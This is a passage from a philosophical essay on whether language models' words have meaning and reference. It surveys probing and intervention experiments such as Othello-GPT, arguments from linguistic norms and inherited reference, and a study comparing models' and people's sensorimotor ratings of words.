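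The first is accuracy. On questions that the model should be able to answer, what researchers read from the state should mostly match the facts. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell found that a probe could use a model's activations to separate true sentences from false ones, with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts. None of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is about chance. The probe had therefore not found a state that accurately marked truth across both kinds of sentence.

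Coherence requires the state to be logically consistent and to mark paraphrases the same way. A state fails if it marks "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true but marks the same sentence as false when its halves are swapped. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state should not mark both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true.

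Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works whatever the subject. A state that separated true from false sentences about the sizes of numbers, but not about the locations of cities, would fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the standard is partly for researchers' convenience, since a model might represent truth in a piecemeal way that is hard to read. They also report weak evidence that existing models don't meet the standard.

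The fourth standard is that the model uses the state. Suppose a prompt describes a rainy day and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was probably using the state. If no such change affects what it recommends, the state fails the standard. Use is hard to test more broadly because what a model does with a belief also depends on what else is happening inside the model. For example, true beliefs would help a model deceive as well as inform.

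No single standard is enough. For example, a state that marked sentences as "believed by most Westerners" could be coherent, and also accurate on any test made of well-settled facts.

### How researchers verify a representation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has a state that separates the furniture sense of "table" from the statistical sense. She collects a few thousand sentences that contain the word, labels each one 1 for furniture or 0 for statistics, and runs them through the model. At a chosen layer she records the activation for the word "table". She then trains a probe to predict the label from the activation alone. A linear probe computes

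p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, which the researcher reads as the probability that the table is furniture. Training adjusts w and b until the probe makes few errors, but doesn't change the language model.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses only two to show the arithmetic. Suppose the trained probe has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −1.

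- In "After dinner she wiped the table", the activation is (3, 1). The score is 2×3 − 1×1 − 1 = 4, and p is about 0.98.
- In "The export figures are in the table", the activation is (0.5, 2). The score is 2×0.5 − 1×2 − 1 = −2, and p is about 0.12.

If the probe does well, the activations carry information about the two senses in a form that a simple calculation can extract, but this does not show that the model uses the information. A complicated probe might recover the original words from the activations and learn to tell the senses apart itself. Researchers therefore prefer small probes, and they can check whether a probe is powerful enough to succeed by memorisation alone. If the probe does badly, that is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because it may be there in a form the probe cannot extract.

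The researcher next tests the probe on sentences that she kept out of the training set. This shows whether the probe merely memorised its examples, but the new sentences can share a hidden bias with the old ones. If all her furniture sentences came from novels and all her statistical ones from reports, the probe may have learned to separate novels from reports. She can check this with a furniture catalogue, and with a novel in which an accountant reads a table of figures. Such tests reveal only the confusions that someone thinks to check for, and Azaria and Mitchell did not check for negation. Yetman replies that a state can carry useful information about a thing indirectly, as neurons early in the visual system respond to patterns on the retina and still inform an animal about objects. This is a fair defence of probing, but it weakens the conclusion, because the indirect link may not hold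 in other kinds of text.

Finally, she changes the activation and watches the output. Subtracting 1.2 times w from the first activation gives

h′ = (3, 1) − 1.2 × (2, −1) = (0.6, 2.2)

The probe's score for h′ is 1.2 − 2.2 − 1 = −2, the same as for the sentence about exports. She gives the model the text "After dinner she wiped the table, which has four", replaces the activation for "table" with h′, and lets the model finish its computation. Without the replacement, "legs" should be a likely next word. If the model uses the state to separate the senses of "table", the replacement should make "legs" less likely and "columns" more likely.

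A shift of this kind is good evidence that the state plays the role the researcher supposed. If the output turns to nonsense, she has learned only that the edit damaged something. An unchanged output does not prove that the state is unused, because a second mechanism may produce the same output. Yetman compares this to a house struck by lightning during a kitchen fire, when either one alone would have burned it down. The edit may also disturb other properties that the same numbers encode, so Harding suggests checking that probes for other properties still give roughly the same predictions afterward.

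Even a perfect result leaves partly open what the state stands for, because "columns" should replace "legs" whether the state stands for pieces of furniture or for a way people write about them. Yetman takes no position on which it is, and more experiments of the same kind would not settle the question.

### A worked case: Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over the opponent's discs when they trap them in a line. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on millions of games written only as lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no mention of the rules, the discs or the board. According to Yetman, the model's moves were legal 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained it again without a quarter of the game tree (the branching set of all possible games) and tested it on ordinary games,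 and its moves were still legal 99.98 per cent of the time. Many of the test games came from the missing quarter, so the model cannot have been looking up stored games.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. But only non-linear probes succeeded, which made it more important to check whether the model represented the board or the probes were computing it from the moves. To test this, the researchers edited the activations to change the probed state of a square, then looked at which moves the model predicted. The predictions matched the edited board, even when this made them illegal in the actual game. The method also worked for boards that no legal series of moves could produce.

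Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why the linear probes had failed. They trained new ones to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and these succeeded. The same black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" a turn later, so a linear probe for "black" had to detect something that reversed with every move. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a vector to the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit.

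The first researchers had therefore found the right information but described it in the wrong terms. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" and "white" into "mine" and "yours", and it took a different probe to show which description the model encodes simply. This also shows why a failed probe is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

The board state only partly explains how the model plays. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the model often computes its next move before it computes the board, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then. Goldstein and Levinstein cite 2024 work by Lin and colleagues suggesting that the model gets from board to move by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. In the same year, Vafa and colleagues tested models on Othello, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that models that pass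 the usual tests can still differ in how coherently they represent the task. These findings count against saying that the model has grasped the game, but they don't remove the evidence for a board representation, because a model can represent the board well and still use a patchwork of rules to choose a move.

Othello is also an unusually easy case. A complete list of moves determines the position of every disc, whereas a sentence about a table leaves out almost everything about the table. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves observe that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar in that they permit some moves and forbid others, and they doubt that modelling such rules amounts to modelling the physical world.

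### Does a network contain symbols at all?

Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary had symbols and lacked only their meanings. One could object that a neural network differs from the learner because it adds and multiplies numbers, and its designers put no symbols among them. The arithmetic already accounts for every output, so we have no reason to assign meaning to any part of the network unless some explanation requires us to treat that part as a symbol.

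The best reply is to accept the condition and argue that explanations sometimes do require representations. Yetman borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder despite changing obstacles. Describing the squirrel's nerves and muscles gives a different explanation for each attempt, whereas saying that it represents the feeder's location explains all the attempts together.

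Interpretability researchers have found similar cases in large models. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this was more than a correlation. The pattern responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions, including one about the most fattening food at McDonald's.

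In 2025, researchers traced chains of such patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model activates features for rhyming words before it writes the line that leads up to them, and that it answers some factual questions by combining separately stored facts. The same core features become active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts of the network handle only the last step. A list of the arithmetic operations for each language would not show what the three computations have in common. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to accept activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. These models also worked well beyond their training material and could reveal faults that further training had introduced. Their success would be surprising if the activations had no stable interpretation.

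Showing that a network contains representations does not show that they are about the right things. Yetman discusses an imaginary translation program that sorts English words by their pairs of letters. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the program translates it as *chaton*. Yetman argues that the program's categories are themselves representations, so this kind of sorting is not an alternative to representation. But the categories represent letter pairs, and nothing in the program stands for cats.

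It is also hard to decide which patterns count as representations. Researchers found the bridge pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Because researchers don't specify these items in advance, Goldstein and Levinstein think the method partly answers the suspicion that researchers impose their own categories. But Beckmann and Queloz note that some of the items may be statistical artefacts, and Williams and colleagues point out that the experimenters' settings determine how fine or coarse the list is. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and would judge each division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention.

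It is sensible for researchers to divide a network into states in whatever way is useful, but this raises a problem for representation-based accounts of meaning. One division might contain a single state for tables, and another, equally useful, might contain separate states for dining tables and billiard tables. There may then be no fact about which internal state makes the model's word "table" about tables.

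## Whether linguistic practice can give a model's words their meaning

Some philosophers think that public practice gives words their meaning. On this view, a model's "table" is about tables for much the same reason as everyone else's, and we can know this without examining the model's activations or settling which internal state stands for tables. There are two arguments for this conclusion, one from the norms by which speakers use a word and the other from the history that links a word to what it names.

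### The octopus and the bear

Both arguments respond to a worry that Bender and Koller illustrated in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. One day a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller think the octopus would give itself away, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any actual stick. It has received only linguistic form, the observable signals, and they argue that nobody can learn from form alone how words map onto things.

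Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, thinks the bear is a poor test of understanding. Following Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson, he points out that most people could not tell A how to fight off a bear either, and we don't conclude that they fail to understand English. So familiarity with sticks is not enough to give good advice. To show that it isn't necessary either, he adds two more islanders, C and D, who have become world-class at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. If the octopus listened to them for long enough, it could give A excellent advice without ever encountering a stick.

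The original story makes it plausible that a system will fail in a situation its text has not prepared it for. But the octopus had neither sticks nor any talk of bears, so the story does not show which of the two it needed. In Gubelmann's version, the octopus has the talk but still no sticks, and it no longer fails. Bender and Koller could choose an emergency that no islander has ever discussed, but many people holding sticks would also handle that emergency badly.

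In Gubelmann's version, the octopus gives good advice, so it can now do the task it was supposed to fail. He concludes that anyone who is still worried is worried about a philosophical question. His version does not show that the octopus's word "stick" is about sticks, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### The argument from norms

Gubelmann argues that the philosophical question depends on a doubtful picture of language, in which a word gets its meaning from a link to a thing. He prefers the pragmatist view that language is a social practice with norms. On this view, "This is a dog" means something and "tkr br drkg" doesn't because English speakers have norms for making a claim with the first but not the second.

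He takes the details from Brandom, who holds that making a claim changes what a speaker is committed and entitled to. Someone who says that the earth is flat has to defend this when a listener mentions photographs from space. If her claim stands, it entitles her to add that nobody can fly round the world. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. For Brandom, words get their meaning from the difference they make to what follows from a claim. "This ball is red" commits a speaker to "this ball is not white all over", but "this ball is old" does not, and that is one difference in meaning between "red" and "old".

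When applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. The norms of a community of speakers fix what its words mean.
2. Those norms leave patterns in what the speakers write.
3. A language model trained on enough of this writing comes to use words as the norms require.
4. So the model's words have meaning, whether or not anyone has verified an internal representation of what they are about.

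Gubelmann does not set out his argument in steps, and he is more cautious about the conclusion. He says that models *might* pick up linguistic meaning in this way and that the grounding problem does not arise for them, but he leaves open whether they can understand anything.

Words like "gold" pose a problem for the first premise, as they did for criteria. The premise survives if the norms also require speakers to apply the word to whatever shares the nature of the samples. But speakers must consult the samples to follow such a norm, and a text-only model has no samples to consult.

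A sceptic may object to the second premise on the grounds that text contains only facts about which words occur near each other. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, replies that statistical analysis often uncovers variables that the data do not record. In an early kind of word vector, the step from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody labelled any word as masculine or feminine. So text can preserve traces of the norms.

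It does not preserve all of them, however. Wittgenstein counted the activities that surround talk as part of a word's use, and Grindrod himself remarks that a collection of texts is an impoverished record of use in this sense. Text is also full of mistakes, lies and jokes, so a model has to infer what people ought to write from what they did write. Written corrections such as "that's a bench, not a table" presumably help.

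The third premise would fail if models only repeated stored sentences. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, answers that models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to find a more general way of predicting it. He separates inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another, from referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. He thinks it odd to deny that models have inferential semantics when they do so well on tests of synonymy and of whether one sentence follows from another.

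Gubelmann wrote that the models of the time were not particularly good at drawing valid deductive inferences. He meant this as evidence against crediting them with an inner language of thought. But if Brandom is right that inferences give words their meaning, the same weakness would also count against Gubelmann's own third premise. The weakness may have been temporary, since he relied on research from before developers trained models to work through problems step by step. Even perfect inference would leave Kripke's puzzle about addition unsolved, though that puzzle arises for people too.

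Gubelmann also argues that the success of language models favours his theory of meaning over Bender and Koller's. Theirs, unlike his, predicts that some linguistic tasks are out of reach for a system trained on text, yet models have managed one supposedly impossible task after another. This is fair evidence against the prediction about the bear. But Gubelmann himself says that philosophers raise the grounding problem despite flawless performance, so better performance can hardly settle it.

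### Conforming to a norm and following one

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if it is enough for a model to do what the norms require. A cat that walks over a chessboard and pushes a pawn two squares forward has done something the rules allow, but it hasn't made a move. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein therefore distinguish acting in accordance with a norm from following it. Gubelmann draws the same distinction in a footnote, saying that someone who follows a norm must be able to decide not to, which in factual talk often means being able to lie. In another paper from 2024, he argues that speech acts, such as claiming or promising, need an agent.

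A model's conformity to norms, unlike the cat's, is no accident, because training adjusted the model's weights until its output resembled the writing of people who were following norms. A system that uses tools to pursue a task through many steps also looks more like an agent than a program that only completes sentences does. But neither fact shows that a model ever decides whether to observe a norm.

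A more promising reply is that a word can have a meaning even when the person who produces it is not following any norm for it. A child who recites a Latin grace without understanding it is not following the norms of Latin, but her words still mean what they mean in Latin. If that is right, the objection limits what we can say about the model as a speaker but does not affect what its words mean.

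### Who answers for a chatbot's claims

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Brandom but reaches a conclusion much less favorable to language models. For Brandom, making a claim means taking a position that other people can challenge and may force the speaker to give up. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks to a chatbot, only the person does any of this. People decide whether the output is correct and answer for the consequences, and the output counts for something only if people take it up.

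Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer that a table will bear 100 kilos, and the table collapses under 60. The customer complains to the shop. The chatbot may produce an apology, but it has no reputation or money to lose. Fenoglio thinks a more capable model would be in the same situation, because taking part in a practice of this kind requires a position that no level of skill can secure. A spectator's decisions don't count in a football match, even if she knows the rules better than the referee. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

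People mark down a model's bad answers during post-training, and the model changes as a result, but this is weak evidence that they hold it to account, because a piano tuner also corrects a piano. The customer's complaint is a better reason to think the chatbot's words had meaning. She complains that its sentence was false, and it could be false only if it meant that the table would bear 100 kilos. Fenoglio holds that tokens carry no meaning on their own and acquire it when people interpret them. But if the customer had read "100" as "10", she would have misread the sentence by the norms of English, which were in place before she opened the chat. Her interpretation therefore does not decide what the sentence meant. Fenoglio gives a strong argument that the chatbot has made no commitment, but it does not show that the sentence lacked a meaning.

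### Inherited reference

The child's grace is in Latin because she learned it from people who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to speakers of Latin. Some philosophers think such a chain can give a word its reference even if the speaker contributes little.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue from a comparison of two inscriptions. At a picnic, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. Unlike the ants, Luke has said something, though it is false because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

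Suppose Luke had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until he read that sentence in a bad article. His only substantial belief about Peano is false of Peano but true of Gödel. Luke has said something false about Peano, though he would have said something true about Gödel if his beliefs settled whom he was talking about. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude, with Kripke, that his word refers to Peano because it reached him through a series of speakers and writers that began with Peano.

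Putnam added what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, and may know only that both are trees. But if one of them points at an elm and says "that's a beech", she is mistaken, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam explains this by saying that she defers to experts, using the word for whatever kind of tree they apply it to. This explanation works less well for "table", since ordinary speakers know about as much about tables as anyone.

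A language model might inherit reference in the same way. Bender and Koller are right that it receives only strings of symbols, but people had used those symbols to refer to things, and the symbols keep that history whether or not the model has access to it. If a model reads Luke's article and produces the sentence about Peano, its use of the name may trace back to Peano just as Luke's does. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this. They see the main question as whether a model belongs to a community of speakers as Luke does, and they think its ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence that it does.

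They support this with the case of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to write sensible messages. Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The case shows that someone can refer to things without having perceived them or anything like them. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is human and we readily assume he has thoughts and wants to express them.

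Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from two theories of language. Gareth Evans held that each name has a practice, a body of information that circulates under the name. Producers have met the person and can recognise him, and they add information to the practice. Consumers rely on what the producers supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we can all use it to refer to him. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of all their words. He likes that this partly supports the sceptic, since models would then depend on people for any connection to the world. But Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he cannot rely on Evans's authority for the most important step in his argument.

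The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, extends her account of functions to words. She holds that words survive because speakers and hearers both benefit from them. A declarative sentence has the function of giving hearers true beliefs, and it keeps this function even when it fails. A particular use gets its meaning from the history of copying behind it, so the speaker need not be in any special mental state.

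On this theory the ants' trail means nothing, because the usefulness of the word "Peano" played no part in producing it. Grindrod says the same of a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one. He thinks a large language model is different because it has analysed the factors that led people to use a word, and this analysis helps explain why it produces the word. But the simple program also takes its words from human text. If only the language model's words have meaning, the difference must lie in the two systems' internal states, so we still have to ask about those states.

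The arguments from inheritance and from norms can lead to different conclusions. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. It writes as well as a model trained on Wikipedia. It uses words as English norms require, so its words have meaning if conforming to those norms is enough. But no chain connects its "Peano" to Peano, so it has inherited no reference. In the opposite case, Luke knows almost nothing about how people use "Peano", but his word has the history that inheritance requires.

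Putnam's Twin Earth example distinguishes the two arguments more clearly. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet where the liquid called "water" looks and behaves exactly like ours but has a different chemical composition, which Putnam calls XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have used "water" in the same ways and written the same things about it. According to Putnam, the word still referred to different liquids, because each community had acquired it in the presence of a different one.

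### Whether a word needs a speaker's intention

Kripke required each speaker in a chain that passes along a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person he got it from. He thought the chain alone was not enough, because someone could receive the name "Napoleon" that way and then use it to refer to his pet aardvark.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what a speaker's words mean depends on the speaker's intentions. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means that. She has still said something false, so her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They add that any set of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages,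 and that a speaker's intentions are needed to select one. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but may be about a car in Britain.

These intentions can be very simple. A child need not think about conventions when she says "bat", as long as her concept of the animal explains why she says it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even such simple intentions. The software that cuts text into tokens assigns "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, and training rewards the model only for predicting tokens. They conclude that the model's outputs have no meaning, only what they call *ersatz meaning*, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. If a chatbot mentions bats when asked whether any mammals can fly, the reader takes the word to mean the animal because only that would answer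 the question.

The claim about vectors is true only of the input. Later layers adjust each vector to its surroundings, and Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on the language model BERT in which different senses of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters. There is also some evidence that internal states guide what a model goes on to write, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for rhyming words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could insist that such states concern only words. Defending the model's words by pointing to internal representations also weakens the argument from norms, which was supposed to do without them.

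A defender of norms therefore has reason to deny that every use of a word needs an intention. Grindrod draws on Emma Borg, who argues that people may have needed intentions to set up a language's conventions without needing them each time they follow one. Sita's intention determined which of two existing meanings "bat" had, but a word with only one suitable meaning might not need a speaker's intention to have it. The infinitely many possible languages also matter little, since the model got its words from actual English. The surrounding text can often settle the remaining ambiguities. When a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, the conversation makes it clear that the name does not refer to the boxer.

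Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have compared language models to photocopiers, which have no intentions but produce meaningful copies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning. But they argue that it does only because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a language model puts words together in new ways. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the way the model combines words is sensitive to whether the result is intelligible.

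Hattiangadi and Schoubye then imagine that all the training text was in English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings for its expressions. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, the model would have the same weights and produce the same output. So, they argue, the model is not sensitive to what the text means. This is a good objection to the claim about sensitivity, but it does not refute the argument from inheritance, because Twin Earth showed that two speakers can be alike inside and refer to different things. Someone who accepts Putnam's verdict can say that one model's words have English meanings and the other's have English\* meanings.

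### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy doubt that words refer to things. They defend internalism, on which the meaning of a word depends on the mind of the person who uses or hears it. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they say that people, rather than words, refer. On this view, the marks in Luke's message and the ants' trail are the same kind of data, and the difference is that readers suspect an intention behind the message. They conclude that neither a language model nor its words can refer, because the model has no intentions and lacks the mental structures that connect human language with the world.

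They also argue that causal chains suit only a narrow class of words, mainly names and words for natural kinds. It is hard to say what "democracy" would trace back to. It is also unclear what place "here" refers to when a chatbot writes it, or whom "us" includes. Grindrod concedes that much more work is needed on words such as "that". This seriously limits the argument from inheritance, although the argument works better for "table" than for "democracy", because people who learned "table" could usually see and touch some tables.

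But Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to say that a model's output is false if it writes that Peano taught in Bologna, without making its falsity depend on each reader's interpretation. They suggest that a model's output can be *about* the same subject as the same words from a person, even though the model refers to nothing. For example, a chatbot's summary of research on electrons is about electrons, and we can judge it by what electrons are like.

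This gives most defenders of inherited reference nearly everything they need. If "electrons have a positive charge" is false because of what electrons are like, the word "electrons" does what reference was meant to do. The remaining dispute is over whether to call this reference and whether the model itself does any of it.

### Meaning, referring and asserting

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a word the model produces has a meaning, which can include a reference of its own. A stronger claim is that the model refers to something by using the word, and the strongest is that the model asserts something.

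People can use a word that refers to something without referring to it themselves, and they can refer to something without asserting anything about it. A child who recites a Latin sentence about Caesar, without realising that "Caesar" is a name, produces a word that refers to Caesar, but she does not refer to him herself. An actor who plays a professor and says "Peano was Italian" may well refer to Peano, but he asserts nothing about him, unlike Luke, who both refers and asserts.

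The argument from norms supports only the claim that the model's words have meaning. Its support is strongest for the part of meaning that depends on connections between words, which text records well. It cannot show that the model asserts anything, because on Brandom's theory asserting something involves taking on a commitment, and Fenoglio gives good reasons to think that chatbots take on none. This is slightly awkward for Gubelmann, who treats the speech act as the basic unit of meaning and denies that models can perform speech acts. He can say that the meaning of their words derives from people who do perform them. The example of the octopus that learned from bear experts supports none of the three claims, since it shows only that text can be enough for good advice.

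The argument from inheritance supports the claim that some of a model's words, mainly names and words for kinds of thing, refer. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only this and leave open whether the model itself refers. Grindrod goes further, drawing on Evans's view that consumers of a name use it as fully as producers do. If a model is a consumer, it refers to Aristotle when it writes "Aristotle". But this holds only if speakers can take part in a naming practice without intending to, which Kripke, Evans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny. Their objection is much stronger against the claim that the model refers than against the claim that its words have meaning.

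None of these arguments shows that a model asserts anything, and Grindrod explicitly sets speech acts aside. When a chatbot writes "yes, that is true", the words can have their ordinary meaning although nobody has vouched for them, so a user who relies on the answer cannot treat it as someone's assurance that it is true.

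## The word "table": what correct use requires and what text supplies

The argument from norms assumes that a model trained on enough writing comes to use words as other speakers require. For "table", much of what they require involves seeing and handling tables. Wilfrid Sellars, the American philosopher whose work Brandom built on, classified what speakers do with words, and his classification lets us check how much of it a text-only system can do.

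### Moves into, within and out of language

Sellars (1974) argues in *Meaning as Functional Classification* that every language depends on three kinds of learned behaviour. A speaker makes an entry move when she perceives something and responds with suitable words. "This is a table" is one of his examples. She makes a move within language when she goes from some words to others, usually by a valid inference. She makes an exit move when words lead her to act, for example when she thinks "I will now raise my hand" and raises it.

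A competent speaker can do at least the following with "table":

- Entry: she can pick out the table in a furnished room, find it by feel in the dark, and refuse the name to an ironing board.
- Within language: from "there is a table in the kitchen" she can infer that the kitchen contains furniture and that there is somewhere to put a cup.
- Exit: when someone asks her to lay the table for four, she fetches the plates and puts them in the right places. When someone tells her that it wobbles, she wedges a piece of card under a leg.

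Sellars thinks speakers make these moves out of trained habit rather than by consulting rules. A child says "this is red" in front of red things because her parents encouraged that response and discouraged others. Her parents know the rule, and she conforms to it before she grasps it. This part of the theory fits neural networks quite well, since training also strengthens some tendencies and weakens others without requiring the network to intend the result.

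A reliable response is not enough for an entry move. Iron reliably rusts in the wet, but its rusting is not a remark about water. Sellars holds that a child is only making noises until she has learned how her utterances function in the language, so an entry move requires some ability to move within language. For text-only systems, the question is whether moving within language also requires the ability to make entry moves.

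A text-only system can go from "there is a table in the kitchen" to "then you can put your cup down". It cannot pick out a table, because tables affect it only through what people write, and it cannot lay one, because it produces only text. It can still make some entry and exit moves. Sellars counts words among the things that speakers can perceive and produce, so "This is a '2 + 2 = 4'" can be an entry move. A text-only system can respond to a sonnet with "this is a sonnet", and it can write one on request. It can therefore make all three kinds of move with words about writing, but only moves within language with "table".

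### The objection from missing moves

This leads to an objection that uses the criteria-based account's own standard:

1. A speaker has full use of a word only if she can apply it, withhold it and act on it by the criteria that her community accepts.
2. The criteria for "table" include how tables look and feel and what people do with them.
3. A text-only system cannot look at anything, feel anything or handle anything.
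4. So a text-only system has mastered only part of the practice, and the criteria-based account does not give it full use of "table".

The conclusion is only about full use. Even if it is correct, the system's word could still have meaning and be about tables, and the arguments from norms and inheritance could both still hold.

One could reply to the second premise that a speaker needs only to know what counts as sitting at a table or laying it, which is roughly what Cavell had in mind. A man paralysed from the neck down cannot lay a table, but nobody concludes that he no longer knows the word. He can still see whether a nurse has laid the table properly, and say so, whereas a text-only system would have to rely on the nurse's report. The missing entry moves, from perception to words, therefore matter more to the objection than the missing exit moves, from words to action.

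Sellars's own claim is also too weak to support the objection. He says that all three kinds of behaviour are essential to any language, which leaves open whether every speaker must make all three with every word. Nobody can make an entry move with "the year 1200", for example, because nobody now can perceive that year. Anyone making the objection must add that speakers of English require one another to recognise and handle tables correctly in order to count as using "table" correctly. They usually do, but they make allowances. If a guest with poor eyesight tries to put his glass down on a table that isn't there, his hosts will attribute the mistake to his eyesight and won't conclude that he misunderstands the word.

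*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) gives a bolder reply, treating the success of language models as evidence about language itself. It argues that because the models use expressions appropriately without any referential link to the world, such a link is not essential to language, though it may help some speakers orient themselves. This inference works only if appropriate use in text is all there is to appropriate use. That is plausible for "therefore", but for "table" it assumes what the objection denies.

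A defender of criteria does better to accept the conclusion and treat mastery as a matter of degree. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, treats grounding in general this way. He distinguishes functional grounding, which concerns a system's internal workings, from social grounding in a community of speakers and causal grounding in the world. He credits language models with a decent amount of functional grounding, but only weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding. Accepting degrees weakens Gubelmann's argument, because the premise that models come to use words as the norms require is then true only of moves within language.

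### What people and models know about looking and handling

A system that cannot look at or handle tables might still know a lot about doing so at second hand. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models' knowledge of this kind resembles people's. They used about 4,400 English words that people had already rated in two surveys. In one, 829 people rated qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a word's meaning is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body.

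Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to four models: GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which were trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were also trained on images. Questions about bodily experience repeatedly produced the reply that a model has no body, so Xu and colleagues asked instead how much humans experience each word through the body.

They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. On the seven dimensions not directly connected with the senses or movement, they found no credible shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for action. All six of these sensory and action comparisons involved GPT-4.

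On sight, touch and actions of the hand and arm, the dimensions that seem most relevant to tables, GPT-4 agreed with people at least as closely as people agreed with one another. It did much worse on hearing. GPT-3.5, the text-only model from the same company, fell short on every sensory and motor dimension.

Learning from images may explain the difference. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions that correlate with vision in people's ratings, and the strength of that correlation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM the figure was 26 per cent. But the companies have not published enough about these models to isolate the effect of images, and Xu and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot. Two other results suggest that images are not the whole explanation. GPT-4 also closed almost the entire gap on taste, from 2.79 standard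 deviations to 0.05, although people's ratings for taste and vision are practically unrelated. And DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did so badly on action. People may seldom write down how they move, or knowledge of movement may have to come from moving. More text of the right kind should help only if the first explanation is correct. The study does not show which one is.

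Each of these ratings is a use of language. A model can give "table" a high score for hands without touching a table, so even perfect scores would not answer the objection. The low scores are a separate problem for text-only models, because they show gaps in the part of the practice that text was supposed to supply.

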